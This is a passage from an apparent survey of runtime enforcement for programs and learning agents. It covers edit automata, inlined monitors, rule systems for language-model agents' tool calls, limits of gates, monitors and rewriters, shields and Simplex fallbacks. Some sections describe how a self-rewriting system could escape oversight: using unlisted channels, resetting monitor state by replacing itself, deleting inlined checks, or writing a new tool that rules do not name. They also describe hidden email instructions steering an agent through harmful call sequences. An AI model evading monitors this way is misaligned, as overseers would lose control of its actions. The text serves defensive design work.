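A monitor that can only halt the program has to decide at the first change. If it allows the change, the program may stop without ever writing the audit entry. If it halts the program, it could block a run that would have satisfied the policy. An edit automaton avoids this choice by holding the changes back until the audit entry is written, while letting the program continue as if they had already happened. If the entry is never written, none of the changes take effect, which also satisfies the policy. Database transactions use the same idea, so either all their steps take effect or none do.

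Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for infinite renewal properties. An infinite run obeys such a property exactly when the trace so far is acceptable at infinitely many points. The empty trace must also be acceptable, and the automaton must be able to compute whether a finite trace is acceptable. Whenever the trace so far is acceptable, the automaton releases everything it has been holding.

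Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, but some liveness properties are not. One example is the requirement that a program eventually closes every file it opens. A program might open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on for ever. It closes every file, but at least one is always open after the first step, so the automaton would hold its actions back for ever. If there is only one file, the automaton can enforce the requirement, because each closing completes a transaction. A monitor that only watches would still never reach a verdict on it.

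In practice, a monitor can hold an action back only if nothing outside the system needs to respond to it in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot hold back an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Nor can it delay an action whose effect depends on timing, such as opening the tank's valve. Inserting an action can also be impossible, for instance if it requires a secret key that the monitor lacks.

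### Outside the program or written into it

A monitor can run outside the program, for example in the operating system. This adds little overhead when the monitor checks requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, because control passes to the operating system at those points anyway. The overhead can be very high when the monitor checks individual memory accesses, since it might have to run at every instruction.

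The alternative is to write the monitor into the program. Software fault isolation does this for memory accesses, and Erlingsson and Schneider extended it to other policies in prototypes for Intel processors and Java. Before the program runs, their tool adds code that updates the state of a security automaton. The added code halts the program if the automaton has no transition for the next instruction. The tool then removes checks wherever they are unnecessary. The program cannot access the variables that store the automaton's state. Anyone who relies on this monitor has to trust the tool that inserted it.

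A self-rewrite affects the two arrangements differently. An external monitor does not depend on the program's code, so the successor runs under the same policy as the incumbent, as long as the successor cannot alter the monitor. But the monitor must still receive every relevant event. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the definition of "send" has to cover them all. If a successor sends data through a channel that the definition omits, the monitor misses the message even though its automaton runs correctly.

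The monitor's state also has to carry over when the system rewrites itself. If the operator restarts the file-reading monitor whenever a new version takes over, the old version could read a confidential file, save its contents and replace itself. The monitor would then restart in the "no file read" state, and the new version could send the contents.

When the monitor is part of the program, a rewrite can remove it, even unintentionally. For example, an agent trying to make its code faster might delete checks that never seem to fail. This kind of monitor stays in place only if a trusted installer reinserts the checks into every successor and the successor cannot change them while it runs.

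### Rules for language-model agents

A language model produces text, and other software turns some of that text into tool calls that do things such as run a program or change a customer's order. A monitor between the model and its tools can therefore check each call before it takes effect.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules for runtime monitors. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the system asks the user to confirm. It can also stop the agent, perform a predefined action, or have a language model reconsider the plan. AgentSpec works with LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents. It checks the rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes.

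Wang and colleagues gave dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop, to an agent controlling a robot in a simulated household. Without rules, the agent carried out 78.57% of the instructions likely to break things and 68.75% of those likely to damage property. With rules, it carried out none of the instructions in any of the ten danger categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

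Results for an agent that writes and runs code were more mixed. The test had 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and the agent tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The rate rises to 91% if two categories in which the agent's code lacked the flaw the instructions asked for are excluded. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. They had written the rules from the test's descriptions of the risks, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the rules would catch risks that nobody has described.

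Evaluating the conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs averaged 9.82 seconds. Waiting for a person to confirm an action, or for a language model to reconsider it, takes much longer than evaluating the conditions.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's model o1 write rules. For the code agent, these flagged 87.26% of the risky cases. Some rules were too narrow, such as one about deleting important files that covered only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule against dangerous pouring that banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

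Blocking unsafe actions does not guarantee that the agent finishes its task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a case in which enforcement intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. By contrast, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking a call sometimes let the agent succeed, because the call would have corrupted records that the rest of the task depended on.

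A runtime monitor often needs to check sequences of calls rather than single calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how instructions hidden in an email can lead an agent through a series of calls that each look ordinary but together do harm. The paper classes AgentSpec as a system that mostly checks individual calls.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks the whole trace. One of its rules requires a shop's customer-service agent to identify the customer before looking up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses an automatic solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another. Three-valued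 monitoring uses the same test to reach a verdict of "false".

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% and completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. For a group of models with downloadable weights, conformance averaged 37.79% without safeguards, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The design should produce full conformance if the formal rules match the written policy. The rise in completed tasks was less predictable, and suggests that a rejected call often leads the model to a better one.

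Agent-C can also check rules such as "after opening a file, close it", because it treats every run as finite. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C checks for unmet obligations. It cannot force the model to meet them, so it may have to end the run with an error. The guarantee for complete runs covers only those that end normally.

The guarantee also assumes that the set of tools stays fixed and that no other process changes the tools' data while the agent is running. Otherwise, the data could change between the check and the action it permits. If an agent could write itself a new tool for reading orders, a rule that named only the old tool would not cover it, and the agent could look up an order without identifying the customer.

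## Which policies each kind of check can enforce

A monitor can enforce more policies than a gate, and a tool that alters a program before it runs can enforce some that no monitor can. Hamlen and colleagues proved this in 2006, using a model in which the check has no more computing power than the program. Such a check cannot determine everything about what the program will do, so the policies it can enforce depend on what it has to determine and when.

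### A machine with three tapes

The model represents an untrusted program as a Turing machine, a mathematical device that reads and writes symbols on tape and can compute anything an ordinary computer can. This version has an input tape in addition to the trace tape, which the enforcement mechanism can read, and a private work tape. The input tape holds everything the program receives only while it runs, such as what a user types or the result of a random choice.

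The first event on every trace is a complete description of the program, so a monitor can read the program's text. Reading an input symbol also counts as an event. The monitor can therefore compute what the program would do next for each possible input symbol, and detect a forbidden event one step before it happens.

A policy divides programs into those that satisfy it and those that do not. Many policies are based on a test of individual runs, and a program satisfies such a policy if every run it could produce passes. The model treats all runs as infinite, so when a program stops, its run continues with an "ended" event repeated forever. Programs that may never stop are the hard cases, because a check could examine every run if it could assume that all runs were finite.

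### What a gate can decide

A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for every program and in finite time, whether the program satisfies it. By definition, these are exactly the policies that sound and complete gates can enforce.

The policy "the program halts within 100 steps" is decidable. In 100 steps, a program can read at most the first 100 symbols of its input. If there are two possible symbols, the gate can simulate 100 steps on each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible beginnings. That is about 10³⁰ simulations, too many to run in practice, but decidability only requires a finite number.

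The policy "the program never writes to the boot sector" is undecidable. The boot sector is the part of a disk that a computer reads at startup, and in the model it is the first 512 cells of the work tape. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Suppose an algorithm D could. Then someone could write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own text. G loops forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what D's output says it will do, so D is wrong about G.

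Any program can be wrapped in another that simulates it without touching the boot sector and writes to the boot sector only if the simulation finishes. The wrapper obeys the policy if and only if the original program never halts. A gate that correctly judged every wrapper would therefore solve the halting problem.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies the same argument to gatekeepers that check AI-written programs. One example program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would mean proving the conjecture. A test run can rule out only small counterexamples.

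Rice's theorem (1953) extends undecidability to every property that depends only on a program's input and output, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that the theorem does not cover properties of the program's description, such as having at most 100 states. The theorem also does not cover "halts within 100 steps", because that property depends on how long the program takes.

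A gate can still prevent violations of an undecidable policy if it also rejects some good programs. To enforce "the program eventually halts", for example, it could accept only programs that halt within 100 steps, which would mean rejecting one that halts after 101. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel, accepts only programs it can prove safe. The share of good programs rejected varies. Pérez-Acle tested a simple rule, which rejects any machine that contains the forbidden operation, on every machine of a certain type with three to five states. The rule accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

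Real computers have finite memory, so in principle an algorithm can decide any such question about them. But a program with one kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² states, far too many for any check to go through.

### What a monitor adds

A monitor can enforce the boot-sector policy because it only has to stop the program just before it writes to one of the 512 cells. It doesn't have to determine in advance whether the program will ever attempt such a write.

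A test that a monitor can apply to finite traces can also be used to search a program for violations. The search lists every finite beginning of every run the program could produce and applies the test to each in turn. If the program violates the policy, the search finds a violation in finite time; otherwise it runs forever. Policies with such a search procedure are called co-recursively enumerable, or coRE. Every policy that a monitor can enforce is therefore coRE.

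Monitors can also enforce practically everything that gates can. For any decidable policy, the monitor runs the gate's algorithm as soon as it sees the first event, which contains the program's text. The algorithm always finishes, and if the program fails the check, the monitor terminates it before it does anything else. Monitors can also enforce some policies that gates can't, such as the boot-sector policy.

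This proof assumes that the monitor can read the program text. A monitor in an operating system often could, but Hamlen and colleagues point out that such monitors rarely analyse it and usually look at single instructions. The assumption can also fail in part, for example when the gate receives the source code and the monitor receives only machine code, which has lost some of the information. Each may then be able to enforce policies that the other cannot.

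### Rewriting a program before it runs

A rewriter takes a program M and produces a new program R(M) in finite time. To enforce a policy P, it must meet two conditions:

- R(M) always satisfies P.
- If M already satisfies P, then R(M) is equivalent to M.

To enforce the boot-sector policy, the rewriter can build a monitor into the program by adding code that checks each step before it runs and terminates the program if the step is a forbidden write. Rewriting can also enforce policies that no monitor can.

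Suppose a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret. Untrusted programs may ask for a listing of the directory, but each must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. A single trace cannot show whether a program obeys this policy, because checking it requires comparing what the program does with what it would have done without the file.

A monitor could run a second copy of the program with the file hidden and compare the two. However, the copies may behave equivalently but take different numbers of steps, so if one has produced some output and the other has not, the monitor may have to wait forever to determine whether the second is different or just slower.

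In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the policy required each program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it received. Comparing the two runs after 1,024 steps rejected 5,433 programs that obeyed the policy, and comparing them after 4,096 steps rejected 5,434. Each of these programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so a longer test did not help.

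A rewriter can avoid the comparison by changing every request for a directory listing so that the result omits the secret file. This change stops programs from reacting to the file and doesn't affect those that would have ignored it, so the rewriter doesn't need to distinguish between them.

| Policy | Gate | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
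| Behaves as if the secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| Halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

The last column depends on what counts as equivalent. If an algorithm can always decide whether two programs are equivalent, then among policies based on a test of single runs, rewriting can enforce only those that a gate can already enforce. The gate could rewrite the program and compare the result with the original, which satisfies the policy only if the two are equivalent. Rewriting can enforce more policies when equivalence is undecidable, such as when it means producing the same output on every input.

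Proof-carrying code can belong to several of these classes, depending on what counts as the program. If the program is the code together with its proof, the host can always decide whether the proof is valid for that code. If the program is the code alone, a search for a proof will eventually find one if it exists, but may otherwise never end. A compiler that produces both the code and the proof is a rewriter, since it may insert runtime checks to make the program provably safe.

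### When a monitor cannot intervene acceptably

Schneider showed that monitors can enforce only safety properties, and noted that they cannot enforce all of them. Viswanathan added that the monitor's test must be computable. Otherwise, a monitor with access to the program's text could "enforce" the policy that the program eventually halts, by deciding at the first event whether it will halt. With this addition, Schneider's conditions describe exactly the coRE policies. Hamlen and colleagues show that this class still includes policies that monitors cannot enforce.

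A monitor may be unable to enforce a policy because intervening would itself break the policy. If a monitor can only halt the program, it cannot enforce "the program never halts", even though a search would find any violation in finite time. A tank monitor may be able to prevent an overflow only by breaking the rule against hasty switching.

A monitor may also find a violation too late. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The policy is that no program may use the resource after announcing that it has finished. One could test this in two ways:

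- Reject the announcement if the program could still use the resource afterwards. This would prevent any conflict, but it requires solving the halting problem.
- Reject the run when the program uses the resource after its announcement. A monitor can easily do this, but by then another program may be using the resource too.

Both tests accept the same programs, so they define the same policy, which is coRE. But only the unworkable test would prevent two programs from using the resource at once. Hamlen and colleagues therefore call it misleading to prove that a real monitoring system can enforce every coRE policy, as Viswanathan had done for a system called MaC.

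Hamlen and colleagues correct this by counting the monitor as part of the system that must obey the policy. The program and monitor together must never violate the policy, and programs that already obey it must run as before. A rewriter must meet the same two conditions. They therefore argue that monitors can enforce the policies that are both coRE and enforceable by rewriting. They prove that, for a suitable definition of equivalence, a monitor can block every violation of such a policy before it occurs without hindering any program that obeys the policy.

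### Why more power does not make monitors better

Monitors usually slow a program down, whereas a gate finishes before the program starts. A monitor may also detect a violation arbitrarily late, and only on some runs. By then the program may have completed half of a task that someone has to undo, whereas a gate detects the violation before the program has done anything. But some policies that a gate could enforce are simpler to enforce with a monitor, which makes mistakes in the enforcement code less likely.

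A gate that never errs may save little computation compared with monitoring at runtime, even when the policy covers only the first T steps of a run and is therefore decidable. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that runs the gate's algorithm on its own text, then performs the forbidden operation if the gate approves it and does nothing if the gate rejects it. Any gate that answers early enough to leave time for the operation is wrong about this program. A gate that is always right must therefore sometimes take a number of steps roughly proportional to T, so in the worst case it has no great advantage over running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks forbidden operations. A faster gate must sometimes make mistakes or give no answer.

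In Pérez-Acle's simulation, each of eight gates had to judge a program written to defeat it. Only the gate that simulated the program for all T steps judged correctly. The other seven failed at every limit tested, from 8 to 1,024 steps.

Random programs were much easier to check. Only 1.6% of the 2.2 million were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length tested. Real software does not consist of random instructions, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a gate would fail in practice. However, they suggest that the theoretical limits matter most when a person or an optimisation process produces programs that exploit the gate's weaknesses.

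### Events a monitor can see but not prevent

Hamlen and colleagues let different monitors intervene in different ways. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) instead divides events into those a monitor can control and those it can only observe. A monitor can prevent a controllable event, such as a login, by terminating the system before it happens. It cannot prevent an event that is only observable, such as a clock tick.

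Two of their policies show what a monitor can and cannot enforce. One forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by blocking the login, although it controls neither the failure nor the clock. The other requires the system to deliver within three time units of every request, unless the system stops in the meantime. After a request and three ticks, the system still complies because it may yet deliver. If the next event is another tick, the system breaks the policy, and the monitor cannot block the tick. Blocking the request would have prevented the violation, but it would also have stopped runs in which the delivery arrived on time.

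Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor that can only terminate the system can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold:

- Every forbidden trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair and that does not end with a merely observable event.
- An algorithm can decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of an allowed one.
- The empty trace is allowed.

The first condition is a stricter version of the definition of safety. It ensures that the monitor can always block the step that makes a violation unavoidable. In the tank example, the monitor controls the valve but can only observe how much water people draw, so it cannot enforce "the tank never runs dry" if people can draw water faster than the inlet supplies it.

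An algorithm can check these conditions for any policy written as a finite-state automaton and construct the monitor if they hold. For automata that also have an unlimited stack for storing earlier events, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a monitor could enforce the policy.

*What Can Be Enforced?* adapts the classes to agents whose tool calls cannot be undone. For these agents, a check that allows or blocks each call can enforce exactly the safety properties for which an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace is still acceptable, except the property that allows nothing. The check cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived, but this check must allow or block the payment immediately.

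### Programs that rewrite themselves

Hamlen and colleagues mention runtime code generation only in an appendix, where they note that one of their machines can simulate another. Applying their classes to self-modifying systems is an inference from the model, and the consequences depend on where the new code comes from.

A system that computes every rewrite from its own code and memory is equivalent to a fixed interpreter that reads the changing program as data. Morse and Kozsik (2026), in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, describe it as a classical result that self-modification adds no computing power. Each kind of check should therefore be able to enforce the same policies as it can for a program that doesn't modify itself. A gate can still decide whether the system halts within 100 steps, because its simulation can follow the rewrites. It cannot decide whether the system will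 ever write to the boot sector, but a monitor can block the write whichever version of the program attempts it.

Morse and Kozsik add that this equivalence ignores timing and external inputs. The interpreter may produce the same results at a different speed, so a proof that the interpreter shuts the tank's valve within two seconds would not automatically apply to the original. The model also assumes that the program cannot alter the monitor or the recording of events.

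A gate has to be stricter than a monitor when code arrives as input. Suppose the tank's controller downloads a new control program every week and runs it without restrictions. A gate that examines the controller at the start has only the downloading code to analyze, so it must allow for every program that could ever arrive. Since one of those programs writes to the boot sector, a sound gate must reject the controller, even if the supplier only ever sends harmless programs. A monitor only has to handle the program that did arrive, and intervenes only if that program attempts the write.

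The monitor can also inspect each download before it runs, because reading input is an observable event. It then acts as a gate for that program, so for an undecidable policy it has to reject some good downloads, although it can accept more if they come with proofs. Another option is to rewrite the downloading code once so that it alters every new program before running it, for instance to hide the secret file from that program.

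Random choices also come from the input tape in this model. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a rewrite written by a language model counts as arriving code even if the language model runs inside the system. A gate that approves such an agent only once, at the start, must cover every rewrite the language model might produce. If the gate instead checks each rewrite when it appears, it must cover only that version's behaviour up to the next rewrite, provided the version cannot bypass or change the gate.

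## Shields and fallback controllers for learning agents

Engineers compute a shield in advance from a model of the system's surroundings, so it can block an action several steps before the violation it could lead to. The calculation covers every choice a controller could make. Like other external monitors, a shield therefore keeps its guarantee when the controller changes, whether by learning or by rewriting itself.

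In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its controller to collect as much reward as possible.

A learning agent has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know, and some of them may be dangerous. Designers can subtract reward for accidents, but the agent learns from this only after an accident has happened. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even after training, nothing guarantees that the agent will never choose an unsafe action.

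### From a requirement to a set of allowed actions

The method of Alshiekh and colleagues starts from two automata. One of them, the specification automaton, tracks whether the trace so far satisfies the policy, much like a monitor built from a temporal-logic formula, and enters an error state when the trace violates a rule. For the tank, it has to record the valve's setting and how much longer the valve must stay at that setting.

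The other automaton is a coarse, finite model of the environment, called the abstraction. It specifies which observations can follow each action, but not their probabilities. It can leave out anything that does not affect safety, such as the heater's energy use, but it must allow everything the real environment can do.

The method combines the two automata into a game between the system and the environment. In each round, the environment makes any move that the abstraction permits, and the system picks an action. The system loses if the specification automaton ever reaches its error state. The game treats the residents as an opponent, even though nobody expects them to draw water maliciously, so that the result holds for every pattern of use in the model.

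An algorithm then works backwards from a list of the states in which the system has broken a rule. It adds every state from which the environment can force the game into a listed state, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The states not on the list form the winning region, from which the system can obey the policy forever. The running time is proportional to the size of the game, though the game can be very large.

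The shield allows an action if every possible outcome stays inside the winning region. Every state in the region has at least one such action, so the agent always has an allowed action. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and the trace so far, it would create a risk of violation that no later choices could remove.

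### The tank's thresholds

In a simplified example, a tank's level is a whole number of litres and must stay between 0 and 100. At each step, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 litre if it is closed. Each new valve setting must last for at least three steps.

A state of the game consists of the level, the valve's setting and the number of further steps for which the valve must hold it (0, 1 or 2). This gives 101 × 2 × 3 = 606 states within the limits. Working backwards from an overflow or a dry tank identifies the losing ones:

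- With the valve open and one more step to hold, levels 99 and 100 lose, because the level could rise to 101 or 102.
- With the valve open and two more steps to hold, levels 97 to 100 lose.
- With the valve closed and one more step to hold, level 0 loses.
- With the valve closed and two more steps to hold, levels 0 and 1 lose.

The other 597 states form the winning region. Once the valve is free to move, the shield applies four thresholds:

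| Action | Levels at which the shield allows it | Worst case at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Open a closed valve | 94 or below | 94 + 3 × 2 = 100 |
| Leave an open valve open | 98 or below | 98 + 2 = 100 |
| Close an open valve | 3 or above | 3 − 3 × 1 = 0 |
| Leave a closed valve closed | 1 or above | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Alshiekh and colleagues require the level to stay strictly between 0 and 100, so their thresholds are one litre stricter, at 93 for opening and 4 for closing. Their game has 602 states.

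The thresholds depend on the flows, the limits and the holding rule, but not on the controller. The shield therefore keeps the tank within its limits whether the controller learns, picks settings at random or is rewritten every night by a language model, as long as the controller can act only through the shielded valve and cannot alter the shield.

Suppose a rewrite adds a second inlet, so that the level can rise by up to 3 litres per step. The old shield still allows opening the valve at 94, so the level could reach 94 + 9 = 103. The opening threshold has to fall to 91, and the threshold for leaving the valve open to 97. The thresholds for closing stay the same.

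Even a correct new shield can be installed too late to prevent an overflow. If the level is 98 and the open valve must stay open for one more step, the tank is safe with one inlet but could reach 101 with two. With two inlets, no shield can rule out an overflow without breaking the holding rule. The operator should therefore compute the new shield first, and connect the second inlet only when the tank is in a state from which the new shield can keep it safe.

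### Offering actions or correcting them

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. When the level is 96 and the valve is closed, for example, a preemptive shield offers only "leave it closed". If the agent chooses to open the valve, a post-posed shield replaces that command with "leave it closed".

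A preemptive shield leaves the final choice to the learner, but the learning algorithm must handle a list of allowed actions that changes from step to step. Several common algorithms have versions that do this. A post-posed shield is easier to add because it also works with a controller that no longer learns. The agent can rank several actions, and the shield then takes the first safe one.

When a shield replaces an agent's action, the designer must decide what the agent should learn about its original choice. Attaching a penalty to that choice teaches the agent to avoid it without an accident. If the agent instead credits the original choice with the reward that the replacement earned, it may keep choosing the unsafe action indefinitely and rely on the shield to correct it. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield active after training in both cases, since even penalties do not guarantee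 that the final controller avoids every unsafe action. If the shield is removed, a controller trained with it may therefore be more dangerous than one trained without a shield.

### Learning behind a shield

Many learning algorithms provably converge on the best controller when the environment is a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs still apply with a shield, because the environment and shield together form a larger Markov decision process. The algorithms then converge on the best controller that the shield allows.

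The argument depends on two conditions. First, the learner must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, unless the environment's state determines the shield's. In the tank example, the learner must know how much longer the valve has to hold its setting. Second, the shield's rule for restricting or replacing actions must stay fixed. If the shield picks replacements at random, the probabilities must not change over time.

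Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in several simulations:

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | Under 2 seconds | No violations, and faster learning |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving obstacle | Under 2 seconds | Found the best path when it ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrections |
| Car driving round a block | 2 seconds | Never crashed; the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
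| Water tank | Under 1 second | Found the best controller much sooner than without a shield |
| Maze with a pursuer, similar to Pac-Man | Under 7 seconds | Cleared the maze from the first episode |

In a further test on the Atari submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance.

These results show that a shield can speed up learning by preventing useless attempts. The two grid experiments, for example, used exact models, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong. A shield can also slow learning down. Koenighofer and colleagues note that visiting unsafe states sometimes helps an agent understand its task, and that a restrictive shield may stop it from finding the best controller.

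The size of the environment also limits shielding. Shielding methods can now handle environments with billions of states, according to Koenighofer and colleagues, but real applications may have far more. Leaving out features that do not affect safety reduces the number of states. A shield for a delivery drone, for instance, can ignore the temperature and the drone's destination if it only has to prevent collisions.

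### Handing control to a fallback

When the game is too large to solve, engineers can start from a controller they have already verified and let any other controller run only while the verified one could still take over safely. Sha described this design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

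The architecture has three parts:

- An untrusted controller, which normally runs the system. It may be complex, and it may learn.
- A trusted fallback, which is simpler and usually performs less well, but keeps the system safe from a known set of states.
- A decision module, which monitors the system and passes control to the fallback before the system can leave that set.

For the tank, the fallback could open the valve below 50 litres and close it at 50 or above, whenever the holding rule allows. This fallback keeps the tank within its limits from every state in the winning region, so the decision module can use the same thresholds as the shield. However, the module hands control to the fallback for a while, whereas a shield typically replaces a single action.

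The switching rule also has to allow for delay. If the fallback can take over immediately, the untrusted controller can keep the valve open until the level reaches 99. If the handover takes one step and the valve stays open during that step, the module has to start the handover at 97. Otherwise the level could rise from 97 to 99 before the handover starts, and to 101 before the valve closes.

Engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A self-modifying system needs something similar. A new controller can start running without its own safety proof because the fallback controller and the switching rule provide the guarantee. A self-editing program can also fall back to an earlier version of itself, but this guarantees safety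 only if someone has verified that version for the current conditions.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the design as separating capability from authority. The learned controller supplies the capability, and the runtime check determines whether the controller may act. The controller may act less often if the fallback can recover from only a few states, because the decision module must then intervene early, even if the controller would have managed well.

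*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots that follow a path. The system has several fallback controllers and works out during operation which states each could recover from in the current context. The decision module can then choose the most suitable fallback and leave the learned controller more room to act. It also restricts switches between fallbacks, because repeated switching can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable. The robots stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation drove them. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control steps.

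The fallback must not fail for the same reason as the controller it replaces. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that running identical copies of a component does not protect against design faults, since every copy has them. Simplex avoids part of this problem by using two different algorithms, but if both controllers read the same faulty level sensor, both may let the tank overflow. *GURU* (2026) lists work that applies Simplex to aircraft flight control and autonomous spacecraft.

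### Checking that reality still fits the model

A shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to build a shield, the system wins as soon as the environment departs from the abstraction, and after that it no longer has to prevent failures such as an overflow. The shield therefore has to be paired with a runtime check that the environment still fits the model, such as ModelPlex.

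In the water tank that Mitsch and Platzer use as their example, the controller sets the net flow f directly, in litres per second. If x is the current level, m the maximum level and ε the longest time until the next decision, their proof requires

f ≤ (m − x) / ε.

Suppose that m is 100 litres, x is 97 litres and ε is 2 seconds. The largest flow the controller may choose is 1.5 litres per second. ModelPlex uses three monitors to check different parts of the argument:

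- The controller monitor checks each decision before it takes effect. It would reject a flow of 1.6.
- The prediction monitor allows for a bounded error in the model. If the real flow can exceed the chosen one by up to 0.25, a choice of 1.4 could bring the level to 97 + 2 × 1.65 = 100.3, so the monitor rejects it. A choice of 1.2 could bring it only to 99.9.
- The model monitor compares the outcome with the prediction. After 2 seconds at a flow of 1.2, the level should be 99.4. A reading of 99.8 does not fit the model, although in practice the monitor needs some tolerance for small disturbances.

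The tank is still safe at 99.8 litres when the fail-safe action takes over, because the prediction monitor had allowed for an error of that size.

The monitors themselves come with proofs. The theorem prover KeYmaera X starts with the condition that at least one run of the model leads from the previous state to the current one. Checking this directly could require solving differential equations and searching through many possible runs, so the prover converts the condition into simple arithmetic in advance. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs from the model to the executable code and tested the result on ordinary robots. The physical environment may still not match the model, so the monitors check for this as the robot runs.

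In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) combine these monitors with learning in a method called justified speculative control. At each step, the model monitor checks whether the last transition fits the model. If the transition fits, the agent may choose only among actions that the controller monitor accepts. Otherwise, the agent may choose any action.

Every state the agent reaches is provably safe as long as the model describes the environment accurately. A proof completed before execution shows that each permitted action preserves an invariant, and monitors check at runtime that the agent takes only those actions and that the environment responds as the model predicts. The guarantee doesn't depend on which learning algorithm picks the action, so it also holds during training.

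The agent gets complete freedom when the model fails because the list of safe actions was based on that model and may now exclude the only action that would help. ModelPlex's fail-safe action also has no proof behind it if the error exceeds the assumed bound. But an agent that tries arbitrary actions has no guarantee of safety, so someone who knows of a cautious action that works under many conditions would do better to use it.

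Fulton and Platzer tested their method on simulated cruise control, in which a car has to follow another without hitting it or losing track of it. They trained controllers with and without the method and ran each from 12,848 starting positions:

| Environment and training steps | Method | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model, 100,000 | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
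| Fits the model, 100,000 | Ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random disturbances, 100,000 | Justified speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random disturbances, 100,000 | Ordinary learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

In the disturbed environment, each step had a 5% chance of moving the cars two units closer together. The few crashes with justified speculative control occurred because of these disturbances, which the model did not include. The safety results are strong, but a car can meet the safety requirement by falling behind, which is not good driving. Even without disturbances, the method produced steady driving from fewer than 4% of the starting positions.

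Rewarding the agent for returning to conditions that fit the model reduced the number of starting positions that led to a crash from 41 to 34 when disturbances occurred in half of the steps. At a disturbance rate of 5%, the number fell from 3 to 2, too small a difference to mean much.

### Shields that accept some risk

An absolute shield guards against a one-in-a-million event as strictly as a likely one. If a sensor could fail at any moment, there may be no action that is safe in the worst case, and the winning region is then empty. Probabilistic shields instead use estimates of how likely each outcome is.

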